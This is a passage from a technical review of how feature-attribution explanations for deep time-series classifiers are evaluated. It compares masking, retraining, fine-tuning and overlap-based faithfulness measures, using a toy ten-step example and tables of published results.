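If both classes contribute the same number of series, this is simply the score of the weaker class, and the score of the stronger class follows by arithmetic. These are some of the results for the occlusion explainer, where 1 is the best possible score and 0 is no better than chance:

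| Dataset and network | Replacement | Mean score | Weaker class | Stronger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, InceptionTime | Zero | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | Gaussian noise | 0.182 | 0.026 | 0.338 |
| Wafer, ResNet | Average of the preceding stretch | 0.329 | 0.038 | 0.620 |
| Wafer, ResNet | Gaussian noise | −0.164 | −0.367 | 0.039 |

On FordA, occlusion seems to do well in one class and no better than chance in the other. On Wafer, replacing masked values with noise instead of a local average turns one of the highest scores in the study into a strongly negative one, with the same network and attributions. Baer and colleagues also found that the replacements with the highest mean scores often had the largest differences between classes. The effect was smaller on ElectricDevices, though averaging over the many pairs among its seven classes may hide some of it.

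The ten-step model shows how this can happen with a perfectly correct explanation. A is also the right explanation when the model predicts "no bump" for a flat series, but writing zeros over zeros changes nothing:

| Replacement | Drop for A, series with a bump | Drop for A, flat series |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Baer and colleagues suggest the same cause for their results, that the networks had learned to associate certain filler values with a class. In the ten-step example, a filler halfway between the classes treats them equally, and a constant of 0.5 was often the best on FordA and FordB. But the highest adjusted score for any constant on these two datasets was 0.039, so even with the classes treated equally, the test showed almost nothing about the weaker class in either dataset.

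The penalty is useful as a warning but less convincing as a way to rank explainers. In the case Baer and colleagues examined most closely, FordB with InceptionTime and local averages, all five explainers scored near zero in class 0, including those that did well in class 1. The replacement is probably at fault, yet the penalty lowers the explainer's score. Reporting the classes separately gives the same warning without penalizing the explainer.

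### Realistic replacements

If the trouble comes from unnatural series, one remedy is to make the masked series natural. *Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers* (Doddaiah, Parvatharaju and colleagues, 2022) does this with an explainer called DEMUX. It sorts real background series into clusters and, for each class, picks one series from the cluster nearest to the original and one from the farthest. It takes values from the far series for time steps that count as evidence for the class, and from the near series for time steps that count against it. DEMUX learns which background series work best as it fits its scores.

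Doddaiah and colleagues claim that this keeps the replacement values within the range the model has seen for each class and time step. This is true of single values, but the joins between two recordings can still be unnatural, as they can in SSET. The joins are likely to be worst where DEMUX borrows from the farthest cluster.

A generative model could avoid visible joins by filling each gap to fit its surroundings, as Menadjiev and colleagues propose for heartbeats in *GRAIL*. Suppose a perfect generator has learned the ten-step dataset, in which half the series are flat and half have a bump at steps 4 to 7. Deleting A leaves 1s at steps 6 and 7, which occur only in series with a bump, so the generator correctly fills steps 4 and 5 with 1s. The prediction doesn't change, so A has a drop of 0. Deleting B leaves only 0s in either class, so the generator fills the gap with a bump half the time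 and a flat line half the time, for an average drop of 0.4.

This is the most realistic replacement possible, and it gives the correct explanation of the model the worst possible score. Masking with the generator measures how much the marked steps add to what the other steps already reveal. Steps 4 and 5 add nothing, because steps 6 and 7 carry the same information. This can help an investigator identify redundant readings, but it doesn't show which of them the model used. A generator also has to be trained and checked, and any gaps in it affect the test result.

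### Retraining after removal

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced for images in 2019, instead adapts the model to the masked data. It removes the inputs that an explainer ranks highest from both the training set and the test set, trains a new model on what is left and measures how far accuracy falls. Masked series are no longer unusual inputs for the new model, because it was trained only on masked series.

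Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, object that the retrained model need not use the same inputs as the original. If ROAR deletes steps 4 and 5 from every ten-step series, the retrained model can still classify all of them correctly from steps 6 and 7. Accuracy doesn't fall, so A gets no credit for identifying the only two inputs that the original model used. Deleting the steps in B makes accuracy fall to 50 per cent, because nothing is left to distinguish the classes. Turbé and colleagues conclude that ROAR reveals properties of the dataset, such as redundancy, and note that its inventors acknowledged this limitation.

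Retraining also introduces a leak, because the position of the mask can reveal the class to the new model. Suppose an explainer marks steps 4 to 7 in every series with a bump and steps 1 to 4 in every flat one, and the marked values are replaced with 0.5. The remaining values are 0 in both classes. The retrained model can still reach perfect accuracy by using the position of the 0.5s, which are in the middle of a series with a bump and at the start of a flat one. ROAR would then count the explainer as having missed the evidence, although it marked the whole bump. Zheng and colleagues credit Rong and colleagues with identifying this leak in 2022. They also raise the practical objection that ROAR needs a new model for every explainer tested.

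### Training with masks from the start

Turbé and colleagues avoid a second model by training the first one on partly masked series. For each batch, they pick a random fraction between 0 and 80 per cent and replace that share of each series with random noise, in blocks of one to seven steps. They use the same kind of noise to test the explainers. They also explain this same trained model, so they avoid the mismatch in ROAR.

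They measure the relative fall in the model's probability S:

relative drop = [S(x) − S(x′)] / S(x)

where x′ is the masked series. Only inputs with positive scores are masked. Their first measure, which they call AUC-top, is the area under the curve of this drop against the share of the series overwritten, starting with the highest-scored inputs. They extend the curve to 100 per cent at its final height, which favours explainers that achieve a large drop with few inputs. The second measure adds AUC-bottom, the area when masking starts from the lowest positive scores:

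F1 = AUC-top × (1 − AUC-bottom) / [AUC-top + (1 − AUC-bottom)]

They describe this as a harmonic mean, but the formula omits the usual factor of 2, so the maximum is 0.5 rather than 1. A reader who assumes a maximum of 1 would think the top scores of about 0.3 are much worse than they are.

Turbé and colleagues tested six explainers on three kinds of network, using a dataset of electrocardiograms, the FordA dataset and a synthetic dataset with six channels of 500 steps. Two of the synthetic channels each contain a wave 100 steps long, and the class depends on whether the sum of the two frequencies is above a threshold. The table gives some of the AUC-top values, where higher is better. The Bi-LSTM reads each series in both directions.

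| Explainer | Bi-LSTM, electrocardiograms | Convolutional network, electrocardiograms | Transformer, electrocardiograms | Transformer, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 | 0.943 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 | 0.929 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.262 | 0.357 | 0.584 | 0.943 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.165 | 0.280 | 0.441 | 0.652 |
| DeepLiftSHAP | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 | 0.800 |
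| Random order | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 | 0.407 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 | 0.362 |

Sampled Shapley values ranked first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset, but they were the slowest to compute. KernelSHAP was within 0.05 of the random order in all nine combinations and below it in four.

KernelSHAP's result is remarkable because Schlegel and Keim recommend it as the best performer in their experiments, and both studies used FordA. The networks and settings differed, but the two tests may also have measured different things. Turbé and colleagues describe KernelSHAP's heatmap for a heartbeat as sparse and without a clear region. Extreme values scattered over a series could easily disrupt the output of a network that was not trained on anything similar. A network trained on scattered noise would be less sensitive to it, and KernelSHAP would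 lose its advantage. If this explains the different results, KernelSHAP's success in the earlier study was largely due to the network's reaction to unnatural series.

Turbé and colleagues' method reduces distribution shift considerably but can't guarantee that it is gone. Their training masks are placed at random, while an explainer's mask may cover only one wave in one channel, a pattern that random masking would rarely produce. Their claim that a fall in the model's probability cannot be due to distribution shift is therefore too strong.

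Training on masked series also changes what the model learns. If steps 4 and 5 are often overwritten, the network may learn to use steps 6 and 7 as a backup and so rely on the entire bump. The test is fair for this network but doesn't evaluate the one that ordinary training would have produced. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* makes the related objection that the method is unrealistic for anyone who has to explain an existing model, and also criticises the use of a single replacement.

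Turbé and colleagues also compared each explainer's scores with the effect of overwriting the inputs. They found that the scores in a heatmap can be read as a ranking of the inputs, but not as proportions of the prediction. An input with a score of 0.1 mattered more than one with 0.05, but it did not necessarily account for 10 per cent of a prediction of 1.

### Fine-tuning a copy

F-Fidelity is a compromise for existing models. Zheng and colleagues briefly train a copy of the model on inputs with up to a fraction β of each input randomly removed, then use that same copy to test every explainer. Because they choose the training masks without looking at any explanation, the copy can't learn anything about the class from a mask's position.

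During the test they never remove more than the fraction β either. If an explanation marks s of the N inputs in a series, they delete a random selection of them, whose share is

α = min(α₀, βN/s)

where α₀ is the share they would otherwise have removed. The score is the average loss of accuracy over these random deletions. A second score removes inputs from outside the explanation, with the same upper limit.

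In the ten-step example, the limit also helps F-Fidelity break the tie between A and B in favour of A, the correct explanation. Let β be 0.2, so that the test can remove at most two inputs, let α₀ be 1, and suppose for now that fine-tuning leaves the formula unchanged. The average drop in probability, which is easier to follow here than accuracy, is 0.8 for A because both of its steps are removed. B marks four steps, and the test removes two of them at random. On average, this removes only one of the two important inputs, so the drop is 0.4. C also has a drop of 0.4. Zheng and colleagues use the same dependence on size to estimate how many inputs matter, although this works only if the explainer is already faithful.

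The assumption about fine-tuning may not hold. If the copy learns to use the whole bump, for example through p = 0.1 + 0.2(x4 + x5 + x6 + x7), both A and B have an average drop of 0.4, so A loses its advantage. Brief training probably changes a model less than ROAR's full retraining, but the user still needs to check that the copy relies on the same inputs as the original. The limit on deletions also weakens the retention side of the test, because removing two of the eight inputs outside A can't show that A is sufficient.

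To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues degraded an explainer with increasing amounts of random noise, so they knew in advance how the resulting versions should rank. They report that F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures did on images, text and time series. The test has the advantage of needing no marked region. But ranking increasingly noisy versions of one explainer is easier than ranking different kinds of explainers, such as one that marks scattered points and one that marks long stretches, and distribution shift does the most harm to comparisons between different kinds.

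### Recommendations and practice since 2025

None of these remedies has become standard. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, which extends the work of Simic and colleagues, finds that no replacement or explainer is best for every dataset and network. The right replacement depends on both the data and what the model has learned. The size of the regions masked at each step matters less. The paper recommends using a diverse set of replacements, weighting them by how well they suit the dataset and the model, and masking in both orders. It combines the perturbation effect size with a version of the degradation score that gives more weight to the first steps masked.

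Its advice to use several replacements is sound, and Schlegel and Keim reached the same conclusion. The weighting needs more care, because if a replacement counts as suitable when it separates the steps that the explainers ranked high from those they ranked low, the explainers' own rankings help determine how they are tested. Baer and colleagues recommend reporting results by class and testing each series with replacements that push the prediction towards different classes. In the ten-step example, this would mean testing A with both 0 and 1, one of which would reveal the effect whichever class the series belonged to.

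Researchers still use simpler tests. In their 2026 comparison of explainers on electrocardiograms, Arends and colleagues overwrote up to 30 per cent of the input and measured the area under the ROC curve, for which 0.5 is chance. The area fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad and 0.65 for DeepLiftSHAP, gradient × input and Saliency. For most of the other explainers it levelled off at about 0.75, and for GradCAM it was still 0.92.

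SmoothGrad may have found the readings the networks relied on most. But it partly failed the researchers' test with random weights, so its heatmaps may to some extent follow the shape of the heartbeat. Overwriting the most prominent parts of a heartbeat would probably ruin any classifier's performance, whatever that classifier relied on. GradCAM marks broad, smooth stretches, and overwriting those may leave fewer jumps for a network to react to. Repeating the masking test with heatmaps from the randomised networks would help separate these explanations. If those heatmaps lowered performance almost as much, SmoothGrad's result would be weak evidence of what the trained networks had learned.

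## Whether the criteria rank explanations alike

If precision, informativeness and similarity measured one quality, they would put explanations in the same order. They don't do so even for the three explanations of the ten-step series, where we know the model's formula:

| Criterion | A (steps 4, 5) | B (steps 4–7) | C (steps 1, 4) | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, planted steps 4–7 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | A = B, C |
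| Recall, planted steps 4–7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | B, A, C |
| Intersection over union with an expert's marks on steps 4–7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | B, A, C |
| Precision, steps the model uses | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A, B = C |
| Prediction drop, zeros | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | A = B, C |
| Prediction drop, straight line | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | B, A, C |
| Prediction drop, perfect generator | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | B, A = C |
| Prediction drop, F-Fidelity | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | A, B = C |
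| Probability after keeping only the marked steps | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | A = B, C |
| Explanation size | 2 | 4 | 2 | A = C, B |
| Series distance, zeros | 1.41 | 2 | 1 | C, A, B |

A matches the formula, but only two of the eleven rows rank it first without a tie, and one of those requires knowing the formula. Series distance gives C the best score for the same reason that it favored Dynamask in the SSET experiment, where Dynamask's prediction drop was zero. The criteria agree more about the worst explanation than about the best. Every row except size and series distance ranks C last or joint last, while the order of A and B varies.

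### Accuracy drop and precision

Ismail and colleagues masked the inputs that each explainer ranked highest in data with a planted signal. In most cases, the explainers with the steepest fall in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall. This is the opposite of the expected result, because masking the inputs that carry the signal should hurt a network most. The explainers' scores for a TCN show the pattern on one layout. The accuracy area is the area under the curve of accuracy as masking increases, so a lower value means a steeper drop.

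| Explainer | Accuracy area, Middle Box | AUPR, Middle Box | Accuracy area, Moving Box | AUPR, Moving Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 64.00 | 0.294 | 92.90 | 0.241 |
| Gradient | 64.90 | 0.331 | 95.35 | 0.225 |
| DeepSHAP | 68.30 | 0.344 | 94.05 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with TSR | 62.20 | 0.399 | 84.00 | 0.335 |

On Middle Box, the three standard explainers rank in opposite orders on the two measures. This is weak evidence by itself, because a reversal of three explainers would occur by chance one time in six. On Moving Box, the gradient is last on both measures, and only SmoothGrad and DeepSHAP change places. The rescaled gradient scores best on both measures in both layouts, so the criteria don't always conflict.

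A more likely main cause of the reversal than distribution shift is that Ismail and colleagues masked inputs by share of the total score, so the number of masked inputs differed between explainers. At the 50 per cent level, an explainer that gave all 2,500 inputs the same score would have 1,250 of them masked, while one that put half its total score on 100 inputs would have only those 100 masked. Flat scores therefore make accuracy fall faster and also lower the weighted precision, because more of the total score lies in the background. This could produce the reversal without any deeper conflict between the two criteria. Distribution shift probably isn't the main cause, because the masked inputs were replaced with fresh draws from the background process. The rescaled gradient multiplies two scores, which probably concentrates them on fewer inputs, so its steep drop in accuracy is more impressive.

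Ismail and colleagues give a different reason not to compare explainers on accuracy loss alone. If accuracy stays the same after masking, the explainer may have marked the wrong inputs, or the remaining inputs may have given the network enough evidence.

### Opposite verdicts on the two classes

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) scored the same attributions by overlap and by masking. They used datasets built with controlled differences between the classes to find out why masking tests on real data had favoured one class over the other.

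Each series has one channel of 150 steps and is random noise with one pattern added at a random position. The pattern is a level shift, a bell-shaped pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In four datasets, the pattern lasts 60 steps in both classes but is twice as high in class 1. In the other four, the height is the same, but the pattern lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1. The researchers trained ResNet and InceptionTime on 1,000 series per dataset and explained their predictions for 300 test series with the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion. Both networks had accuracy and F1 scores of at least about 0.9 on every dataset, except for InceptionTime on pulses of different heights, where its F1 score was 0.70.

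For overlap, they corrected the area under the precision-recall curve for chance:

AUC-PR′ = (AUC-PR − share of the series that the pattern fills) / (1 − that share)

After the score is corrected for chance, a random heatmap gets about 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Without the correction, chance alone would give 0.2 for a 30-step pattern and 0.4 for a 60-step one. The masking test used the degradation score and replaced as many steps as the pattern contained, one at a time, with either zeros or noise like the background.

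These are the overlap scores, averaged over both networks and all three explainers:

| How the classes differ | Pattern | AUC-PR′, class 0 | AUC-PR′, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Level shift | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Height | Pulse | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Height | Sine wave | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Height | Trend | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Length | Level shift | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Length | Pulse | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Length | Sine wave | 0.29 | 0.42 |
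| Length | Trend | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Overlap is higher for class 1, the class with the higher or longer pattern, on seven of the eight datasets. The degradation score is higher for class 0 on six, so the two measures rank the classes in opposite order on at least five datasets. This reversal is clearest for ResNet. With InceptionTime, masking also gives class 1 higher scores on several datasets.

Baer and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between the two measures for each series and averaged the results by dataset and class. The averages range from −0.18 to 0.29. For sine waves of different heights, the average is −0.18 in class 0 and 0.11 in class 1. A researcher could therefore tell very little from the degradation scores alone about which attributions covered the pattern.

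The two measures come closest to agreeing on level shifts, where both scores are low and differ less between classes. Baer and colleagues suggest that the explainers mark the points where the level changes instead of the whole raised stretch. Such a heatmap covers little of the planted region, and removing a few isolated time steps barely affects the prediction.

They acknowledge that their overlap measure assumes a good attribution covers the entire pattern. This is doubtful for some of their patterns. A 60-step pulse is below 14 per cent of its peak height for a third of its length, where noise largely hides it, and the first steps of a trend are close to zero. A network gains little from using those steps, so a faithful heatmap would leave them out.

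The comparison between classes has a similar problem. Suppose the bump in the ten-step series covers steps 4 and 5 in class 0 and steps 4 to 7 in class 1, and a model returns 0.1 + 0.4(x6 + x7) as the probability of the long bump. The output depends only on steps 6 and 7, so a heatmap that marks these steps is faithful for both classes. Its overlap precision is 1 for the long bump but 0 for the short one. Replacing both steps with 0.5 lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.5 in either case, so the classes score the same under masking despite their very different overlap precision.

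This could explain why overlap favoured class 1, but not why masking favoured class 0. In the datasets with different lengths, the researchers masked 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1, which makes the averages hard to compare. They masked equal numbers in the other four datasets, so the difference there must have another cause, perhaps a replacement value that the network associates with one class.

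The class with the better score mostly differs between the two measures, so I don't think the class differences support Baer and colleagues' conclusion that explainers perform better on some classes. Masking the planted pattern itself would be a useful check, since a perfect explanation would highlight exactly that pattern. If the degradation score were still higher in class 0, the difference would come from the network or the masking test, not from the explainers.

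### Keeping a fifth of the series

Two measures of the same criterion can disagree. *AnchorMoE* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a classifier that cuts a series into short patches and adds up their contributions, so its attribution is part of the calculation of the prediction. The paper compares these attributions with those of eight other explainers and a random ranking on seven public datasets, using two measures of informativeness.

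The first, I(20), is the accuracy of a classifier retrained on only the 20 per cent of time steps that the explainer ranks highest. The second, Gap, is a degradation score based on accuracy, with averages from the training data as replacements. Higher is better for both. These are some of the results for two of the datasets:

| Explainer | I(20), NATOPS | Gap, NATOPS | I(20), Cricket | Gap, Cricket |
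|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnchorMoE | 0.837 | 0.307 | 0.940 | 0.186 |
| FIT | 0.844 | 0.238 | 0.880 | 0.131 |
| TimeX | 0.852 | 0.080 | 0.880 | 0.049 |
| Dynamask | 0.833 | 0.111 | 0.866 | −0.003 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.648 | −0.010 | 0.681 | −0.007 |
| Gradient | 0.563 | −0.162 | 0.681 | 0.061 |
| Random | 0.624 | 0.008 | 0.713 | −0.008 |

On NATOPS, TimeX ranks first on I(20) but fourth on Gap, while AnchorMoE ranks third on I(20) and first on Gap. Still, the same four explainers take the top four places on both measures, and the rank correlation over all ten rows of the full table is about 0.9. The measures agree less on Cricket, where the correlation is about 0.6. There, a retrained classifier reaches 87 per cent accuracy using only the time steps Dynamask ranks highest, yet removing those steps first does no more damage than removing the lowest-ranked ones first.

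The random ranking helps to explain this. On Cricket it has an I(20) of 0.713, higher than integrated gradients or the plain gradient. Randomly chosen steps are scattered over the whole series, much like a recording at a lower sampling rate, and a retrained classifier can learn from what remains. A high I(20) is therefore weak evidence of which steps the original classifier used. The random ranking's Gap stays between −0.008 and 0.058 on all seven datasets, so a reader can at least use the Gap to tell when an explainer does better than chance.

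Xie and colleagues conclude that I(20) alone cannot establish faithfulness. They are right, but they also benefit from this conclusion, because their AnchorMoE has the highest Gap on every dataset but not always the highest I(20). On Heartbeat, for example, FIT has an I(20) of 0.777, compared with 0.729 for AnchorMoE.

Overlap was measured only on synthetic data. On a synthetic dataset with a conspicuous pattern unrelated to the label, integrated gradients has an AUPRC of 0.734 and FIT has 0.578. But on all seven real datasets, FIT has the second-highest Gap, well above that of integrated gradients. The order may differ because of the data as much as the criterion, since nobody applied both criteria to the same attributions.

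Comparisons with a reference can conflict in the same way. The picture version of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' bird-silhouette experiment compared every explainer with the same reference. Integrated gradients tied for the highest similarity score (0.380), and LIME had the lowest (0.293). But LIME had the highest AUC (0.932), while integrated gradients were near chance (0.510). LIME separated the bird from the background very well but didn't give the parts of the bird the right weights.

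### Faulty measures and different properties

These conflicts may arise because some of the measures are faulty, or because they correctly measure different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue mostly for the second. They prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the other two. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the change that occurs.

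A variant of the ten-step model shows how two sound measures can conflict. Let p = 0.1 + 0.5 max(x4, x5) + 0.3x6, which is 0.9 on the original series, and use zeros as the replacement:

| Explanation | Drop after deleting the step (higher is better) | Drop after keeping only the step (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Step 6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Deletion ranks step 6 above step 4 because step 5 can substitute for step 4 when it is removed, while retention ranks step 4 higher because it supports more of the prediction on its own. Both rankings are valid, since faithfulness doesn't specify whether an explanation should identify the inputs that are necessary for the prediction or those that are sufficient for it.

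Shanklin and colleagues break a measure of faithfulness into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine those responses. They argue that the intended use should determine these choices. Their main example is a lender in the United States that must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. An engineer looking for a backup sensor for a heart monitor might reasonably choose retention, while one asking which sensor failure would change the diagnosis would choose deletion.

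They also require the assessment to use the model's output. By that rule, overlap with a planted region isn't a measure of faithfulness, since it is computed without the output. Overlap shows whether an explanation covers the evidence in the data, while masking shows how the model responds to a change. I think this difference best explains the conflict between A and B in the ten-step table, and it probably explains much of the conflict that Baer and colleagues found.

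But some disagreements come from measurement errors rather than differences in the properties measured, and choosing a purpose won't resolve them. Deletion with a straight line and deletion with zeros are supposed to measure the same thing, yet the straight-line replacement ranks B above A, only because it leaves half the evidence in place when A is deleted. The uneven masking in the Ismail experiment may be another such error.

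The experiments on trained networks can't cleanly separate the two causes, because nobody knows exactly which inputs those networks used. There is some evidence that the criteria agree when explanations differ greatly in quality. In the AMEE experiments on planted data, masking nearly always ranked the exact planted region first and always ranked the random explanation last. The disagreements are mostly among the explainers in between, which are the ones researchers want to compare.

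### Several scores and better controls

The most common response is to report several scores. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev and colleagues test every explainer with both neutral replacement values, which produce unnatural series, and generated ones, which resemble real data. They report overlap, robustness, completeness and the computation required separately, and make a claim only if it passes a significance test corrected for the number of comparisons.

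Keeping the scores separate is better than averaging them, because the winner on average depends on which measures happen to be included. Over the eleven rows of the ten-step table, A's average rank is 1.68, narrowly better than B's 1.77. Without the row for explanation size, B is ahead, with 1.65 to A's 1.70.

More scores also don't necessarily mean more evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that explainers designed to satisfy completeness trivially pass a completeness test. *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, found that two of its faithfulness measures did not correlate with the others. These two were more likely noisy than detecting something the others missed, because they also failed to distinguish reliably between explainers.

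Controls take little effort to add and are more informative than another score. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) uses two in its masking tests, a random ranking and a ranking of inputs by absolute size. The second is especially useful for explainers that tend to follow the height of the signal, because it shows whether they do better than removing the tallest parts.

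Researchers should also report results for the worst class or condition, as Gumpfer and colleagues did for electrocardiograms. If that result is poor, they should check it with a different replacement or reference, because the measure may be at fault.

### Damaging explanations on purpose

The measures can be tested on explanations of known quality. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) damaged explanations by known amounts and checked whether six measures detected the damage. They used tabular data, not time series. Infidelity failed this test when they shuffled the explanation, and complexity and sparseness, which measure how widely the scores are spread, ranked the damaged explanation above the intact one.

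The result for infidelity is worrying because infidelity is supposed to measure faithfulness. The other failure is less surprising because complexity and sparseness, like Crabbé and van der Schaar's mask entropy, depend only on the attribution scores.

The sixth measure is Selbæk and Hammer's own. It turns an explanation into a curve for each feature, adds the curves up and checks how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on new data. This is a strict test for a model that adds its inputs, but it would penalize even a perfect explanation of the model with the maximum, because no sum of separate curves can reproduce a maximum.

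Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on noisy explanations. Following a proposal by Rong and colleagues, they also checked whether a measure ranks explanations the same way when the most important inputs are removed first as when the least important are removed first. Agreement between the two rankings is reassuring when the explanations differ only in their amount of noise, but it is too strict as a general requirement. For example, step 4 and step 6 in the model above rightly change places between deletion and retention.

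A measure that doesn't detect damage to an explanation is unfit for comparing explainers, but when two measures pass this test, it can't determine which to use. Suppose we damage A by moving one of its marks from step 4 to step 9. Its intersection over union with the expert's marks falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and its F-Fidelity drop shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4. Both measures pass, yet intersection over union ranks the undamaged A below B, while F-Fidelity ranks it above B.
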